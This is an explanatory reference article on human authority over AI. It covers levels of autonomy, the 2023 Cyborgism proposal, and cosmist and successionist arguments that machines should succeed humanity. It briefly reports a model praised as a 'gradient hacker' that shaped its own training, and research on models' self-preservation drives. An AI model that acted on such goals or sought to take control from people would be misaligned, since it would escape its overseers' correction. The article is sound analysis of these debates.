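# Whether humans should remain decision-makers when they work closely with AI

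## What it means for a person to remain the decision-maker

Many people, including doctors, programmers, consultants and scientists, now work closely with artificial intelligence (AI). They ask a question of a language model, a program that produces text in reply to text, then read the answer, correct it and ask again. The model is often faster than the person and sometimes more accurate, so people disagree about whether the person should keep making the decisions. The disagreement covers two questions. The first is who should decide in a given piece of work today, such as a diagnosis or a change to a program. The second is whether people or machines should direct the future in the long run. An answer to the first does not settle the second, because someone could hand every diagnosis to a machine and still want people to govern the world.

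### One diagnosis under five arrangements

Suppose a 62-year-old man comes to a clinic with four weeks of low fever, night sweats and back pain. His doctor has to find out what is wrong, and the clinic has a language model that can read his record.

The doctor may work unaided. She takes the history, thinks of a spinal infection, cancer and tuberculosis, orders tests and settles on a diagnosis.

Alternatively, she can make the decision herself, using the model's output as advice. She gives it her notes, it returns a ranked list of possible causes, and she uses as much of the list as she likes.

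The doctor can instead steer each step, repeatedly choosing the direction of the work while it is under way rather than judging a finished result. She adds that the man had a tooth out two months ago, and the model moves endocarditis, an infection of the heart valves, up its list of possible diagnoses. She listens to his heart again, hears a murmur, reports it, and asks which tests would show whether he has endocarditis or only a spinal infection.

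Under a veto arrangement, the AI enters a diagnosis and orders blood cultures and antibiotics by itself, but the doctor has fifteen minutes to cancel the orders before they go out. If the doctor had no chance to cancel them, the AI would be deciding alone, and the doctor would learn about the treatment from the record.

Deciding involves several powers, and these arrangements divide them differently between people and AI. The powers are setting the goal (find the cause, and spare the patient a risky biopsy if possible), proposing answers, choosing among them, approving the choice before it takes effect, and being able to stop the process.

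| Arrangement | Sets the goal | Proposes | Chooses | Approves | Can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor unaided | Doctor | Doctor | Doctor | Doctor | Doctor |
| AI advises | Doctor | Both | Doctor | Doctor | Doctor |
| Doctor steers | Doctor | Both, in turn | Doctor, at each step | Doctor | Doctor |
| AI decides, doctor may veto | Clinic | AI | AI | Doctor, by silence | Doctor, for fifteen minutes |
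| AI decides alone | Clinic | AI | AI | Nobody | Clinic, by switching the system off |

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) similarly distinguishes between prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. For example, a model might predict a 70 per cent chance of endocarditis. Deciding whether to start six weeks of antibiotics also depends on how bad a missed infection would be compared with needless treatment.

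People seem least likely to lose the power to set goals, partly because machines still need somebody to give them a task. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, judges that human scientists remain better at identifying questions that are important and not merely tractable. But a goal is rarely complete at the start. For example, a doctor's instruction to "find out what is wrong with him" doesn't specify how certain the doctor wants to be or how much discomfort the tests may cause, so whoever chooses the tests decides both.

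*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sets out a closely related scheme for agents, AI systems that pursue a goal through many steps with little human help. It defines five levels by the role that remains for the user. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent when needed. A collaborator plans and works alongside the agent and can take over its tasks at any time. A consultant gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads. An approver steps in only when the agent meets an obstacle it cannot resolve or needs a signature for a consequential action. An observer can only read the logs and press an emergency off-switch. Companies have begun to adopt the scheme. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting an organisation's agents by risk, uses these five levels and calls for stricter governance as autonomy rises.

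The consultant and approver roles look more alike on the screen than they are. In an example from Feng and colleagues, an agent writes a report on the economic effects of generative AI. If the user is a consultant, the agent may ask what the report should achieve. If the user is an approver, the agent has already picked a bullet-pointed format and asks the user to approve it. Both users answer a question, but the approver answers after the agent has done the proposing and most of the choosing.

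Feng and colleagues also argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. Designers can require a very able agent to ask before every action, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple task. If that is right, a model's superior accuracy is a reason to hand over some of the powers, but it does not by itself determine who decides, because people can weigh that reason against others.

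### Formal and effective authority

The table shows who formally holds each power. Formal authority is the recognised right to make or approve a decision, granted by a licence, a law or an employer's rules. Effective authority is real influence over the outcome. The doctor has it if the patient would have received a different diagnosis or treatment had the doctor judged differently.

A person can have the right to overrule a model without having much influence over the result. Suppose a doctor has a busy morning and opens the model's notice an hour late, after the orders have gone out. She had the right to cancel them, but her opinion can no longer change anything. A harder case is a doctor who sees every notice in time but lets every order through because she assumes the model knows better. She could cancel any of them, but she forms no judgement of her own, so she arguably has little influence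 over the result. Feng and colleagues list this "rubber stamping" among the unsolved design problems of the approver's role.

Effective authority can also exist without formal authority. A model that only advises has no formal right to diagnose, but if the doctor always accepts the first item on its list, the model's ranking determines the diagnosis. Most real cases lie somewhere in between. The informative ones are those in which the doctor and the model disagree, because they show how often the outcome follows the doctor's view.

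### In, on and over the loop

Engineers and regulators usually describe the person's role by its relation to a loop, the repeating cycle in which a system takes in information, selects an action and carries it out. A human is in the loop when the cycle cannot finish without her, as when the model advises and the doctor has to write the order. A human is on the loop when the system runs by itself while she watches and can intervene, as under the veto arrangement. A human is over the loop when she sets the system's limits and monitors its overall results without following individual cases. The clinic's medical director, for example, might allow the model to treat bladder infections in adults but not in children, read the monthly error figures and withdraw the system if they rise. Some writers say "over" where others say "on".

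These positions in a process are a poor guide to effective authority. The doctor in the loop may click through forty orders without reading them, while the director, who sees no patients, changes thousands of treatments by moving one threshold. The software writer Jon Udell, quoted in Willison (2026), dislikes the most familiar of the phrases, "human in the loop", because it "cedes authority to the machines" by making the process theirs and the person a component. He would rather call it the people's loop and say that people invite agents into it. His objection is about language, but it bears on who sets the goal, a power that the three prepositions don't cover.

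### Close work and delegation

In a tightly coupled workflow, a person and an AI system respond to each other's output many times before finishing the result, whereas in one-off delegation the person states the task once and gets back a finished product. King draws roughly this distinction between scientific software that assists research under close human direction and agentic systems that plan and carry out multi-step computational studies.

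The contrast between delegating to a computer and working closely with it is older than language models. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) imagines a commander directing a battle with the computers of the day. The commander formulates the problem today and spends tomorrow with a programmer. Next week the machine calculates for 47 seconds and prints twenty feet of numbers, which yield only a tactic worth simulating, and by then the battle is over. Delegation suited problems that people could think through in advance. Licklider wanted "very close coupling" between people and computers for the rest, including those where the difficulty lies in finding the right question.

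Working closely with an AI model gives a person more chances to decide, but she may not use them. She can exchange fifty messages with the model and follow its suggestion each time. Or she can have it write three complete drafts and still keep real control of the outcome by rejecting two.

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023), a field experiment on knowledge workers, describes two styles of working closely with AI. A "centaur" divides the tasks clearly between person and AI, while a "cyborg" works with the AI at every step. A centaur doctor examines the patient and reasons about the cause herself, and has the model search for drug interactions. A cyborg doctor builds the list of possible causes with the model, line by line, and may be unable to say afterwards which of them suggested a heart valve problem.

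Three of the same researchers later studied who controls what within each style. *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026) reports on 244 consultants who used GPT-4, now an old model, on a business problem. The researchers used nearly 5,000 exchanges to sort the consultants by who chose what needed doing and who worked out how to do it. Centaurs, 14 per cent of the group, did both themselves. Cyborgs, 60 per cent, chose what to do and let the model shape much of how it was done. Self-automators, 27 per cent (the figures are rounded), gave up both decisions, passing whole workflows to the model and accepting its output with few or no changes. Nobody let the model choose the tasks while doing the work themselves.

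Everyone in that experiment had the same tool, the same task, and the same instructions about working with the model, so an employer who merely requires a human in the loop could get any of the three. The usual records would not show which, because the difference appears only in the course of the exchange with the model. Candelon and colleagues note that a self-automator who accepts the model's output and a cyborg who accepts it after arguing at length can look identical in the data.

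### Augmentation and synergy

Whether the doctor has effective authority is a separate question from whether patients benefit from it. Two comparisons help assess the benefit. Augmentation means that a person with AI performs better than the person alone. Synergy means that the two together perform better than either does alone.

Suppose the doctor alone diagnoses 70 of 100 patients correctly, and the model alone diagnoses 85. When the model answers first and the doctor can replace its answer, they get 80 right. This is augmentation, because the pair does better than the doctor alone, but not synergy, because the pair does worse than the model alone.

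The missing five patients come from her overrides, the cases in which she put her own answer in place of the AI's. Suppose she overrode it thirteen times. In four cases the model was wrong and she was right, and in nine it was the other way round:

85 + 4 − 9 = 80

When the AI is the stronger party and answers first, the pair achieves synergy only if the person corrects more of the AI's errors than she introduces. If this doctor had never overridden the model, the pair would have scored 85. Her improvement over working alone would have grown from ten points to fifteen, but she would have had no effective authority over the diagnoses. A large gain from using AI is therefore not evidence that the person's own decisions contributed to it.

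The calculation works only because the model's answer doesn't change while she considers it. When she steers the model, what she says about the tooth and the murmur changes its answer, so there is no fixed list of model answers to count her corrections against. Licklider expected that in many operations the human and machine contributions would blend so completely that analysts would struggle to separate them.

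### Origins

Licklider came to the subject by logging his own working hours in 1957. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went into getting ready to think, which meant finding papers, converting figures and plotting graphs. He proposed that machines take over this clerical work while people set the goals, form the hypotheses, fix the criteria and judge the results. He qualified the part about goals with "at least in the early years", and he conceded that machines might eventually outdo the brain in most of its functions. He saw the partnership as an interim arrangement that could last ten years or five hundred.

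In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), the engineer Douglas Engelbart aimed to increase a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and derive solutions. In his example, an architect works at a screen with a computer that Engelbart calls the "clerk". The clerk calculates that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings, and the architect decides what to do about the window. Engelbart made no provision for an end to this arrangement.

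The engineers Sheridan and Verplank drew up a ten-level scale of automation for the remote operation of undersea vehicles, running from full human control to a computer that acts without consulting anyone. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) refined the scale by applying it separately to four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A hospital could automate the reading of scans almost completely and the choice of treatment hardly at all. The same paper warned that automation changes people's work rather than simply reducing it. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* supports this with an experiment on a dynamic control task, in which performance was significantly worse when person and system generated the options jointly than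 when either did so alone.

### Four views

Cyborgism, a 2023 proposal, holds that people should steer language models as extensions of their own thinking instead of delegating to agents. The human-authority view is that people should keep certain decisions even where AI is more accurate. The replacement view, which is mainly about work, is that AI should do whole jobs without people, because human effort limits what assistance can achieve. Cosmism, as the AI researcher Hugo de Garis uses the term, is about the long run and holds that humanity should build godlike machines even at the risk of being displaced by them.

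The word "cyborg" has three senses in this debate: the consultants' interleaved working style, the 2023 research proposal, and people adding machine components to their brains to become superintelligent themselves.

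## The cyborgist case for a human who steers the model

Cyborgism began as a plan for AI safety research. Nicholas Kees and janus set it out in the February 2023 essay *Cyborgism*, taking the name from Connor Leahy of the AI safety company Conjecture. The pseudonymous researcher janus first appeared in 2020 on the chat server of the research group EleutherAI, according to *Janus*, a half-joking profile on the writer Gwern's website.

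The plan concerns alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Kees and janus expected that one or more powerful autonomous agents would eventually take control of the long-term future from humanity unless people coordinated to prevent it. Until then, they wanted alignment researchers to get as much useful thinking as possible out of language models without hastening this. OpenAI had recently published a plan in which automated assistants would do much of the research and people would mostly oversee them. Kees and janus proposed instead that people keep directing the research and use the models to extend their own thinking.

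The cyborgist argument has four steps. First, language models, as first trained, have no goals of their own. Second, turning them into agents hastens the arrival of systems that could disempower humanity. Third, people can supply the goals that the models lack. Fourth, people should therefore be the only ones steering. None of these steps requires the person to be more accurate than the model, so evidence that a model diagnoses better than a doctor would not refute the argument.

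### Models that simulate text

The argument starts from base models, which are trained only to predict text. Given some text, a base model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). A program picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Kees and janus call such a model a simulator because repeating this step produces one possible continuation of the text. *Preface to Simulacra and Simulators*, an introduction to janus's writings on the idea, compares base models to simulators of markets or ecologies.

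A base model given the question "What causes endocarditis?" may produce a correct answer. It may also produce nine more exam questions, or a patient's complaint about a cardiologist, because documents that open with a question continue in many ways. Kees and janus argue that a base model never makes a less accurate prediction to push the text towards a preferred ending. They add that part of the network's calculation may anticipate later tokens, but still for the purpose of prediction.

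A person therefore controls a base model through the text it is given. *The Compleat Cybornaut*, a follow-up post from 2023, describes this accumulated context as a powerful way to guide what the model generates, even though it doesn't change the model's weights.

Base models make poor workers. Kees and janus attribute this to the models' lack of four things an agent needs, but they see an advantage in each shortcoming.

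| What an agent needs | How a base model falls short | The advantage for a person who steers |
|---|---|---|
| Pursuit of a goal | The text wanders, and a small change of wording sends it elsewhere | The model continues any line of thought and doesn't resist redirection |
| Coherence over a long text | The model loses the thread and builds on its own mistakes | The person can clear the context and get a fresh attempt |
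| Contact with reality | The model has only general knowledge and whatever is in the prompt | The model reasons readily from false or impossible assumptions |
| Reliability | The quality varies widely | The best outputs can be unusually inventive, and the person can discard the rest |

Kees and janus then argue that each repair to these shortcomings, which most developers treat as faults, also adds a missing piece of a powerful agent. They argue that an automated research assistant will remain a poor substitute for a researcher until developers have made most of the repairs, and that an agent that threatens humanity will probably be close by then. People who use base models as they are can start earlier.

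Kees and janus also argue that training a model to follow instructions and avoid offence narrows what people can get from it. The trained model answers in the voice of one limited character, with that character's biases. A commenter on *Cyborgism* replied that some of this training corrects real errors. A model that writes that men are doctors and women are nurses has learned something false about the world, which is a problem for a researcher too. Kees and janus had conceded in a footnote that such training has advantages, but maintained that avoiding it widens the range of things a researcher can try.

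### Why only the person should steer

People find it fairly easy to keep to a subject, notice obvious mistakes and remember what day it is. Kees and janus therefore propose that the person supply the direction while the model supplies knowledge, speed and unexpected ideas. They compare researchers to assistants who help a brilliant but erratic thinker stay on task.

Kees and janus explain why the person should be the only source of direction by describing thinking as a path of many small moves. Preferences guide the path by nudging it at critical points. A single nudge has little effect, but many nudges in the same direction determine where the path ends. An agent adds a second set of preferences, which also nudge the path. This causes no immediate trouble if the agent's preferences match the person's, but they are hidden inside a neural network, where people have little means of checking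 them. Kees and janus therefore want the person to be in control because "the human is the only one steering", and not just because she is the most powerful party.

Cyborgism calls for the model not to push towards any outcome. This is a stricter standard than effective authority, which a doctor can have even while the model also pushes towards a treatment.

### Agents, genies and oracles

Someone who accepts that agents are dangerous might still want a machine that only obeys orders or answers questions. Kees and janus discuss this using three categories from the blogger Scott Alexander. An agent has a built-in goal, such as stopping global warming, and pursues it without further instruction. A genie carries out an order, such as writing and sending an angry letter to the coal industry, and then waits for the next one. An oracle answers questions, such as how best to stop global warming,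 and leaves the action to people.

Kees and janus leave open whether a genie or an oracle would be safer to use than an agent. They object to the research needed to build either. A genie needs the same skills as an agent and differs mainly in stopping after each order. A good oracle has to aim at the correct answer, break a question into parts, keep track of them, draw on current facts and avoid mistakes, so it has all four of the needs in the table. They conclude that an oracle looks much like an agent in a box, and that work on oracles carries a similar risk to work on agents.

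By this standard, a doctor who consults a chatbot is not a cyborg, however long the exchange, because the chatbot's developers have trained it to answer questions. The consultants whom researchers classed as "cyborgs" wouldn't qualify either, because GPT-4 was already partway to being an oracle. Beyond close involvement, Kees and janus expect a cyborg to operate the model with specialised tools, have a deep feel for its behaviour and be able to partly predict what it will write.

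### Loom

Their main example of such a tool is Loom, a program that janus built for GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Loom sends the user's prompt to the model. *Preface to Simulacra and Simulators* explains that the program generates a chosen number of continuations of a chosen length for the user to sift through. The user picks one and generates new continuations from there, so the text grows as a tree.

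Suppose a researcher types the opening of an essay on why an AI might hide its aims. Loom shows her eight possible next paragraphs. Three repeat her opening, one turns into a poem, and another compares the AI to an employee on probation. She picks the comparison, prunes the paragraphs she can't use, and asks for eight continuations. She can change a word or type half a sentence before going on. If the essay goes wrong three paragraphs later, she can return to any earlier branching point and choose a different continuation.

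Kees and janus compare prompting a base model to rolling a ball over uneven ground. The ball obeys the laws of physics, but the further it rolls, the harder it is to predict where it will end up. When the user chooses every paragraph, the model writes only a short stretch at a time, so its output is easier to predict. Seeing several continuations of the same text also teaches the user how the model behaves, which a single answer cannot do.

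A calculation, which is this reference's own illustration and not part of the essay, shows how much room this leaves for human choice. Information theory measures choices in bits, and a choice between two equally likely options conveys one bit. Choosing one of eight branches conveys up to three bits, because three yes-or-no questions can single out one item from eight. If the researcher chooses at 20 points, she conveys up to

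20 × log₂ 8 = 20 × 3 = 60 bits.

A person who approves or rejects a finished essay conveys at most one bit. Offering more finished essays helps little. A choice among 160 complete drafts conveys about 7.3 bits, and the model would have to write twenty times as much text as it did for the researcher using Loom. Most of her potential influence comes from making choices while the model is still writing the essay.

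Sixty bits is the most her choices can convey. If she takes the first branch nine times out of ten and otherwise picks evenly among the other seven, they convey about 15 bits. If she always takes the first branch, they convey none. The figure also measures only how much she could influence the essay, not how good the essay is. Someone who rolled an eight-sided die at every point would use all 60 bits without improving it. And if the eight branches paraphrase one another, even a careful reader has little to decide.

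### One user's testimony

The evidence that people can steer this way comes mainly from janus's own account, in an appendix to *Cyborgism*. In the summer of 2020, janus began spending hours a day with GPT-3 through AI Dungeon, a text adventure game. The game showed one continuation at a time and took about 15 seconds to produce another. The first was usually far worse than the best one found after enough retries, so janus wrote a program that displayed up to a dozen at once. After getting direct access to the model, janus built Loom.

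By this account, janus usually generates fewer than five continuations, but sometimes more than a hundred, and rarely goes more than a paragraph before choosing again. They write little themselves, often only half a sentence or a single word. Their largest tree has about 10,000 pages, and its longest branch has about 300. They almost always use base models, partly because these produce varied continuations to choose between. They have used the method to explore ideas about alignment, draft posts from outlines and stage discussions with simulated researchers. They were surprised by how precisely they could control the text, and felt able to steer it anywhere without writing a word.

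GPT-3 had not been "massively directly helpful" for alignment research, which janus attributed to the weakness of the model and the difficulty of the field. They placed more value on what they had learned about language models. They say that in 2020, two years before most people recognised the technique, they were already writing about chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. They also say they noticed odd behaviour through long, open-ended use that they would otherwise have missed.

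This account covers about six months of intensive work by one unusually devoted user, with no comparison to what janus would have achieved without the model. It makes a fairly good case that a person can direct a base model through selection, but gives much weaker support to the claim that doing so improves research. Kees and janus themselves call much of the evidence anecdotal.

### Risks that the authors admit

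Kees and janus accept that the plan may not work, or may speed up research too little to matter. They hope that people working with simulators will manage kinds of thinking that neither could do before, but acknowledge that this may be infeasible. Toolmakers could also waste time on programs that researchers don't need.

Kees and janus also worry that making a tool more useful tends to make it more like an agent. Engineers can make a missile more accurate with a better shape and finer aiming, for example, but they cannot predict the wind. A computer that corrects the missile's course solves this problem by giving the missile a little goal-directed behaviour. Each such step makes the tool more useful, so builders keep adding more. Kees and janus warn builders not to assume that a system is not an agent because it needs their approval to act. If it does what an agent would do, they have probably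 built an agent in an unfamiliar way.

A tool that helps alignment researchers may equally help capabilities researchers, who work on making AI more powerful. Kees and janus consider this the weakest part of their plan. They hope that tools for verbal, philosophical work will help alignment more than capabilities, since capabilities research relies on fast trial and error. They also suggest avoiding public demonstrations, keeping code private and abandoning a project that becomes too risky. But they expect the tools to become harder to contain as they improve.

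Finally, developers could use records of human steering to automate the steering. Each choice in Loom records one continuation that the person preferred and several that she passed over. Developers already train models on human comparisons of this kind. They could therefore use a researcher's steering choices to train a model to choose as she does, and she would then no longer be needed to steer.

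The essay's longer-term plan increases this risk. Kees and janus suggest tuning models on the records of people working as cyborgs, to fit each model more closely to its operator. Further steps, which they label extremely speculative, include connecting people through shared personal models and feeding recordings of brain activity to the model, which comes close to the ambitions of de Garis's brain-augmenting cyborgs. They warn that the tuning could turn into ordinary capabilities research, but they don't say how to benefit from these records without making automation easier.

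### Does only the human steer?

Several readers challenged the claim that the person alone steers. One commenter on *Cyborgism*, who was enthusiastic about the proposal, wrote that the claim captures an important truth but does not always hold, because some steering also happens inside the passages the model writes.

Loom's origin supports this objection. While janus was generating fiction with GPT-3, a character mentioned a "Loom of Time". Janus branched the story and had another character ask about it. One branch produced an operating manual that described the interface janus later built. Janus had been selecting for revelations about roughly that puzzle but had not anticipated a manual. By their own account, they got much more out of the system than they put in.

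A person who only selects can't reach an idea that the model never offers. She could type it herself, but she would have to think of it first. So the direction of the text doesn't come entirely from her. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that a base model has no aim of its own, so its influence on the text doesn't consistently work against her aim. But slants in the training text can push many passages the same way without any aim behind them, and a model with no goals can still simulate a character who pursues one across a long story.

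Another commenter's "most fundamental objection" was that nobody knows how to tell whether a person retains control over the cyborg she becomes part of. Control might lie with the person, the machine part, or something in between, and the commenter thought the cyborg was likely to be sufficiently aligned only if the person was in control. Someone else in the thread expected failure to look more like a new set of goals that neither part had before than like a struggle for power. In the essay, Kees and janus partly concede the objection. They see a significant risk of building systems in which the person is not the source of direction, and they want a formal account of agency so that researchers don't have to rely on good judgement.

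Loom offers a partial test of control. The user can return to a branching point, choose as she would have with a different preference, and see whether the text ends up somewhere else. If it does, her choice mattered. But the test doesn't detect changes in her preferences. A researcher may successfully steer towards a conclusion that she holds only because she has been reading the model's text for a month.

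The commenter Flipnash reported something close to this, a state in which there was no longer a barrier between one's own thoughts and the generated text. Flipnash warned that this left users vulnerable to hurtful remarks by generated characters, and that it was easy to lose sleep. janus replied that they knew the state and had deliberately designed interfaces to produce it. They found that seeing many continuations side by side weakened the text's emotional effect, because each one was visibly arbitrary, but text that felt true to them still affected them. In the same discussion, janus advised that only psychologically healthy and resilient people should become cyborgs.

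A commenter also doubted that cyborgism would speed up research much. He or she cited Amdahl's law, which says that the part of a process that can't be sped up limits how much faster the whole can go, and expected a gain of less than 50 per cent. In the 60-bit example, the researcher reads 160 paragraphs to keep 20, and the model has to wait for her at every branching point. Someone replying in the thread accepted that fully autonomous AI would eventually outcompete people who steer, but said nobody yet knew how far human-steered AI could go. That concession somewhat weakens the original plan, which was to get as much useful work as possible done before more dangerous systems arrived, but it would weaken a claim that people should steer indefinitely much more.

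### Steering models trained as agents

Developers went ahead with the repairs that Kees and janus wanted to avoid. The leading models of 2026 begin as base models, but are then trained to follow instructions and carry out long tasks as agents. The premise that models have no goals of their own therefore no longer fits the models most people use. The warning that agents are dangerous could still be right, but a few researchers can do little to delay agents by not building them. Anyone who still wants to be the only one steering has to work with base models and give up the training that makes the leading models dependable over long tasks.

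A person can also use a branching interface with a trained model. She can still choose often, keep the alternatives and learn how the model tends to behave, but her choices may matter less. If training narrows a model's range, as Kees and janus say it often does, eight branches may differ only in wording. Choosing one then still conveys up to three bits but hardly affects where the essay goes. She also has to account for tendencies the training introduced. These changes weaken the safety argument more than the working method, because the safety argument depended on a model that wasn't pushing towards anything.

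The people behind the proposal have since moved in different directions. The *Cyborgism* topic page on LessWrong, the online forum where much of this debate took place, was still a stub in early 2026. It lists a 2024 post by NicholasKees and Sofia Vanhanen on Pantheon, an experimental interface that mixes a user's thoughts with AI-generated ones. In a 2025 profile, NicholasKees describes work on AI tools for group dialogue. He and Vanhanen had founded Mosaic Labs and were building Nexus, a discussion platform meant to improve how groups reason. This work still aims to extend human thought, but it focuses on people talking with one another rather than one person working with a model.

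The change in janus's writing is more striking. In *what makes Claude 3 Opus misaligned* (2025), janus discusses Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic had trained as an assistant, and values it largely for what the model itself cares about. They write that it cares about large ethical and philosophical questions and very little about a startup's code. They consider its lack of interest in code a flaw, because they want AI systems to be good at coding and to care about getting better at it. In the near term, they would also like several different kinds of AI minds to exist, so that no single model has to suit every purpose. In their view, an aligned AI recognises when it is badly suited to a responsibility and tries to change itself or create a different AI to meet it.

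In the 2023 argument, preferences inside a neural network were a reason to keep AI systems from steering, but by 2025 janus was praising a model for its preferences. janus goes further in a remark that Starlight quotes, calling Claude 3 Opus a "friendly gradient hacker", meaning a model that influenced its own training for the better, and judging it more aligned than any target Anthropic had explicitly set. The 2025 post doesn't mention cyborgism or withdraw the earlier argument, so the change of view is inferred from what janus now admires. Part of the older practice clearly remains, since janus says that a year of close attention lets them predict and control Claude 3 Opus better than any other human can.

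Since then, janus has worked with Anima Labs, a non-profit institute that studies language models through long interaction. *A Conversation with Anima Labs* (2026), which records a discussion held in November 2025, describes a wider community known as "the borgs" and identifies their central question as whether models can report accurately on their own internal states. Critics accuse them of confirmation bias, and the evidence is still mostly impressionistic. Anima Labs' research topics include the difference between a simulator and a persona, models' drives towards self-preservation, and interactive tests for properties that fixed tests miss. Its long, open-ended sessions are much like those janus described in 2023. The earlier sessions were meant to extend the user's own thinking, whereas Anima Labs uses them mainly to find out what the model is like.

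## The cosmist case for letting machines succeed humans

Cosmists want humanity to build machines that could take the long-term future away from it, because they think such machines would be greater beings than people. Kees and janus wanted to stop powerful agents from taking that future away.

### De Garis's three camps

Hugo de Garis led projects to build artificial brains in Kyoto, Brussels and Xiamen. He calls a godlike machine an "artilect", short for artificial intellect. As de Garis (1990) explained in *The 21st. Century Artilect*, an artilect experiments on its own design and keeps the changes that work, so humans soon can no longer understand or control it. He also expected people to build clever machines that obey orders, but he did not count these as artilects. He asked whether a permanent ban on artilects might be a "crime" on a cosmic scale.

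De Garis's 2008 paper *The Artilect War* divides humanity into three camps. Cosmists would build artilects, Terrans would forbid them, and Cyborgs would become artilects by adding components to their brains.

De Garis bases the word "godlike" on a calculation. The human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with about 10⁴ connections that signal at up to 10 bits a second:

10¹¹ × 10⁴ × 10 = 10¹⁶ bits per second

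De Garis estimates that an asteroid-sized machine storing one bit on every atom might perform 10⁵² bit flips per second, 10³⁶ times the human brain's rate. The calculation compares processing speed, and he had conceded in an earlier essay that speed does not guarantee intelligence. He also expected handheld devices that store one bit on each atom by about 2020, but none are on sale yet.

Some of his cosmist arguments explain why artilects would be worth building. The "big picture" argument contrasts a person's 80-year life with a universe that is billions of years old and has a trillion trillion stars. Cosmists consider human preoccupations "pathetic" compared with understanding and exploring that universe, which they want artilects to do. Cosmism would also give non-religious scientists something like a religion, in which humanity's destiny is to be the stepping stone to a higher form of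 being. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes one later attempt at such a religion, Way of the Future, a 2015 project to worship a godhead based on AI.

His other cosmist arguments are about why people will build artilects anyway. Curiosity and striving are part of human nature, the artificial-brain industry will become too large to stop, and the defence ministries of rival powers can't let each other get ahead. These arguments support a prediction that could come true even if artilects turned out to be a disaster.

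Terrans mainly reply that artilects might come to see people as pests and could easily exterminate them. Nobody could rule this out in advance, because engineers would evolve artilects by trial and error and could not predict how such complex machines would behave. Terrans also call the cosmists selfish for risking the lives of people who never agreed to the experiment. De Garis expects Terrans to attack before artilects become too strong to defeat, and cosmists to arm themselves in anticipation. He predicts billions of deaths by extrapolating from the rising death tolls of major wars since Napoleon.

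De Garis (2001) placed himself partly on each side, writing "I'm both" in *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* He would find human extinction less tragic than a universe in which artilects were never born, because he thought one artilect would be "worth" a trillion trillion trillion people. He admitted that this sounds monstrous. But he said that a true cosmist would quietly get on with the work, whereas he was raising the alarm so that humanity could still choose to stop.

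His exchange rate settles the matter almost by itself. If one artilect is worth 10³⁶ people, then a chance of one in 10²⁶ of creating a single artilect is worth

10³⁶ × 10⁻²⁶ = 10¹⁰ people,

which is more than are alive today. De Garis doesn't derive the figure. It matches the ratio of processing speeds in his later paper, but processing speed is not a measure of moral worth.

At the end of his talks, de Garis asks the audience whether humanity should build artilects, or godlike machines, despite the risk that they might wipe humanity out. The vote usually splits between 60/40 and 40/60. People who attend these talks are not a representative sample of the public, and he doesn't report how many votes he held or how many people took part. He also asked only about building artilects, so the votes don't show whether anyone wanted machines to take over human decisions.

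### Present-day successionism

Successionism is the present-day view that AI may or should take humanity's place. Sigal Samuel's report for Vox, *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), describes an early dispute about it. In 2015 the Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly accused Elon Musk of "speciesism", an unjustified preference for one's own species, because Musk rejected his view that people should let digital minds take over.

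Samuel also attended an invitation-only symposium in New York in September 2025 on building a "worthy successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. The guests included employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. When a former congressman said AI should remain a tool, the organiser, Daniel Faggella, told him most people in the room disagreed.

Successionists differ over whether succession is good, inevitable or merely acceptable. Faggella thinks it could be good. In his talk he compared humanity to a torch carrying the flame of consciousness, and asked whether people should let AI carry the flame if AI could spread it much further. He contrasted such "cosmic questions" with tying morality forever to "23 chromosomes". *Reframing AI Loss of Control* places him among successionists who explicitly oppose human torment and destruction.

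Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who writes as Based Beff Jezos, also welcomes succession. In 2022 he founded effective accelerationism, a movement to develop advanced AI as fast as possible. He says it "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". He argues from thermodynamics that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into entropy, and that people should help this process along. Even if he is right about the physics, the fact that a future is more probable doesn't make it better.

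Other people expect machines to take control without wanting them to. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes an employee of a large AI company who foresaw permanent rule by a hopefully benevolent AI. He said this was "not my preferred outcome", but he saw no other option once superintelligence exists. Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, describes a similar expectation in *The Silent Consensus* (2026). If human involvement only slows a company down, its owners have a strong incentive to let AI run it, and competition could end human primacy across the economy without anyone choosing it. Ball says this view is common in the industry but does not consider it a positive vision.

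A calmer group would accept succession if it came. The roboticist Hans Moravec said he was "not as alarmed as many" because he considered future machines humanity's "mind children". Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on how machines learn from reward, also compares AI systems to children. In an interview excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, a journalist asked him whether he would be at peace with AI wiping out humanity. He replied, "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA." A researcher at the New York symposium reasoned that the human spirit would survive in the text used to train AI, and said he was okay with human extinction "on the cosmic level".

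### The argument in premises

*In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), by the philosopher Derek Shiller, gives a more careful argument than most of these remarks. The argument goes roughly as follows.

1. People will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way, including consciousness.
2. Designers will be able to leave out human failings such as ageing, cruelty and unfulfillable desires, so these minds could live much better lives than people do.
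3. People should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when it costs them comparatively little, even if doing so changes who those generations are.
4. The land, energy and materials that support human lives could support better artificial lives.
5. Humanity should therefore let artificial beings replace it.

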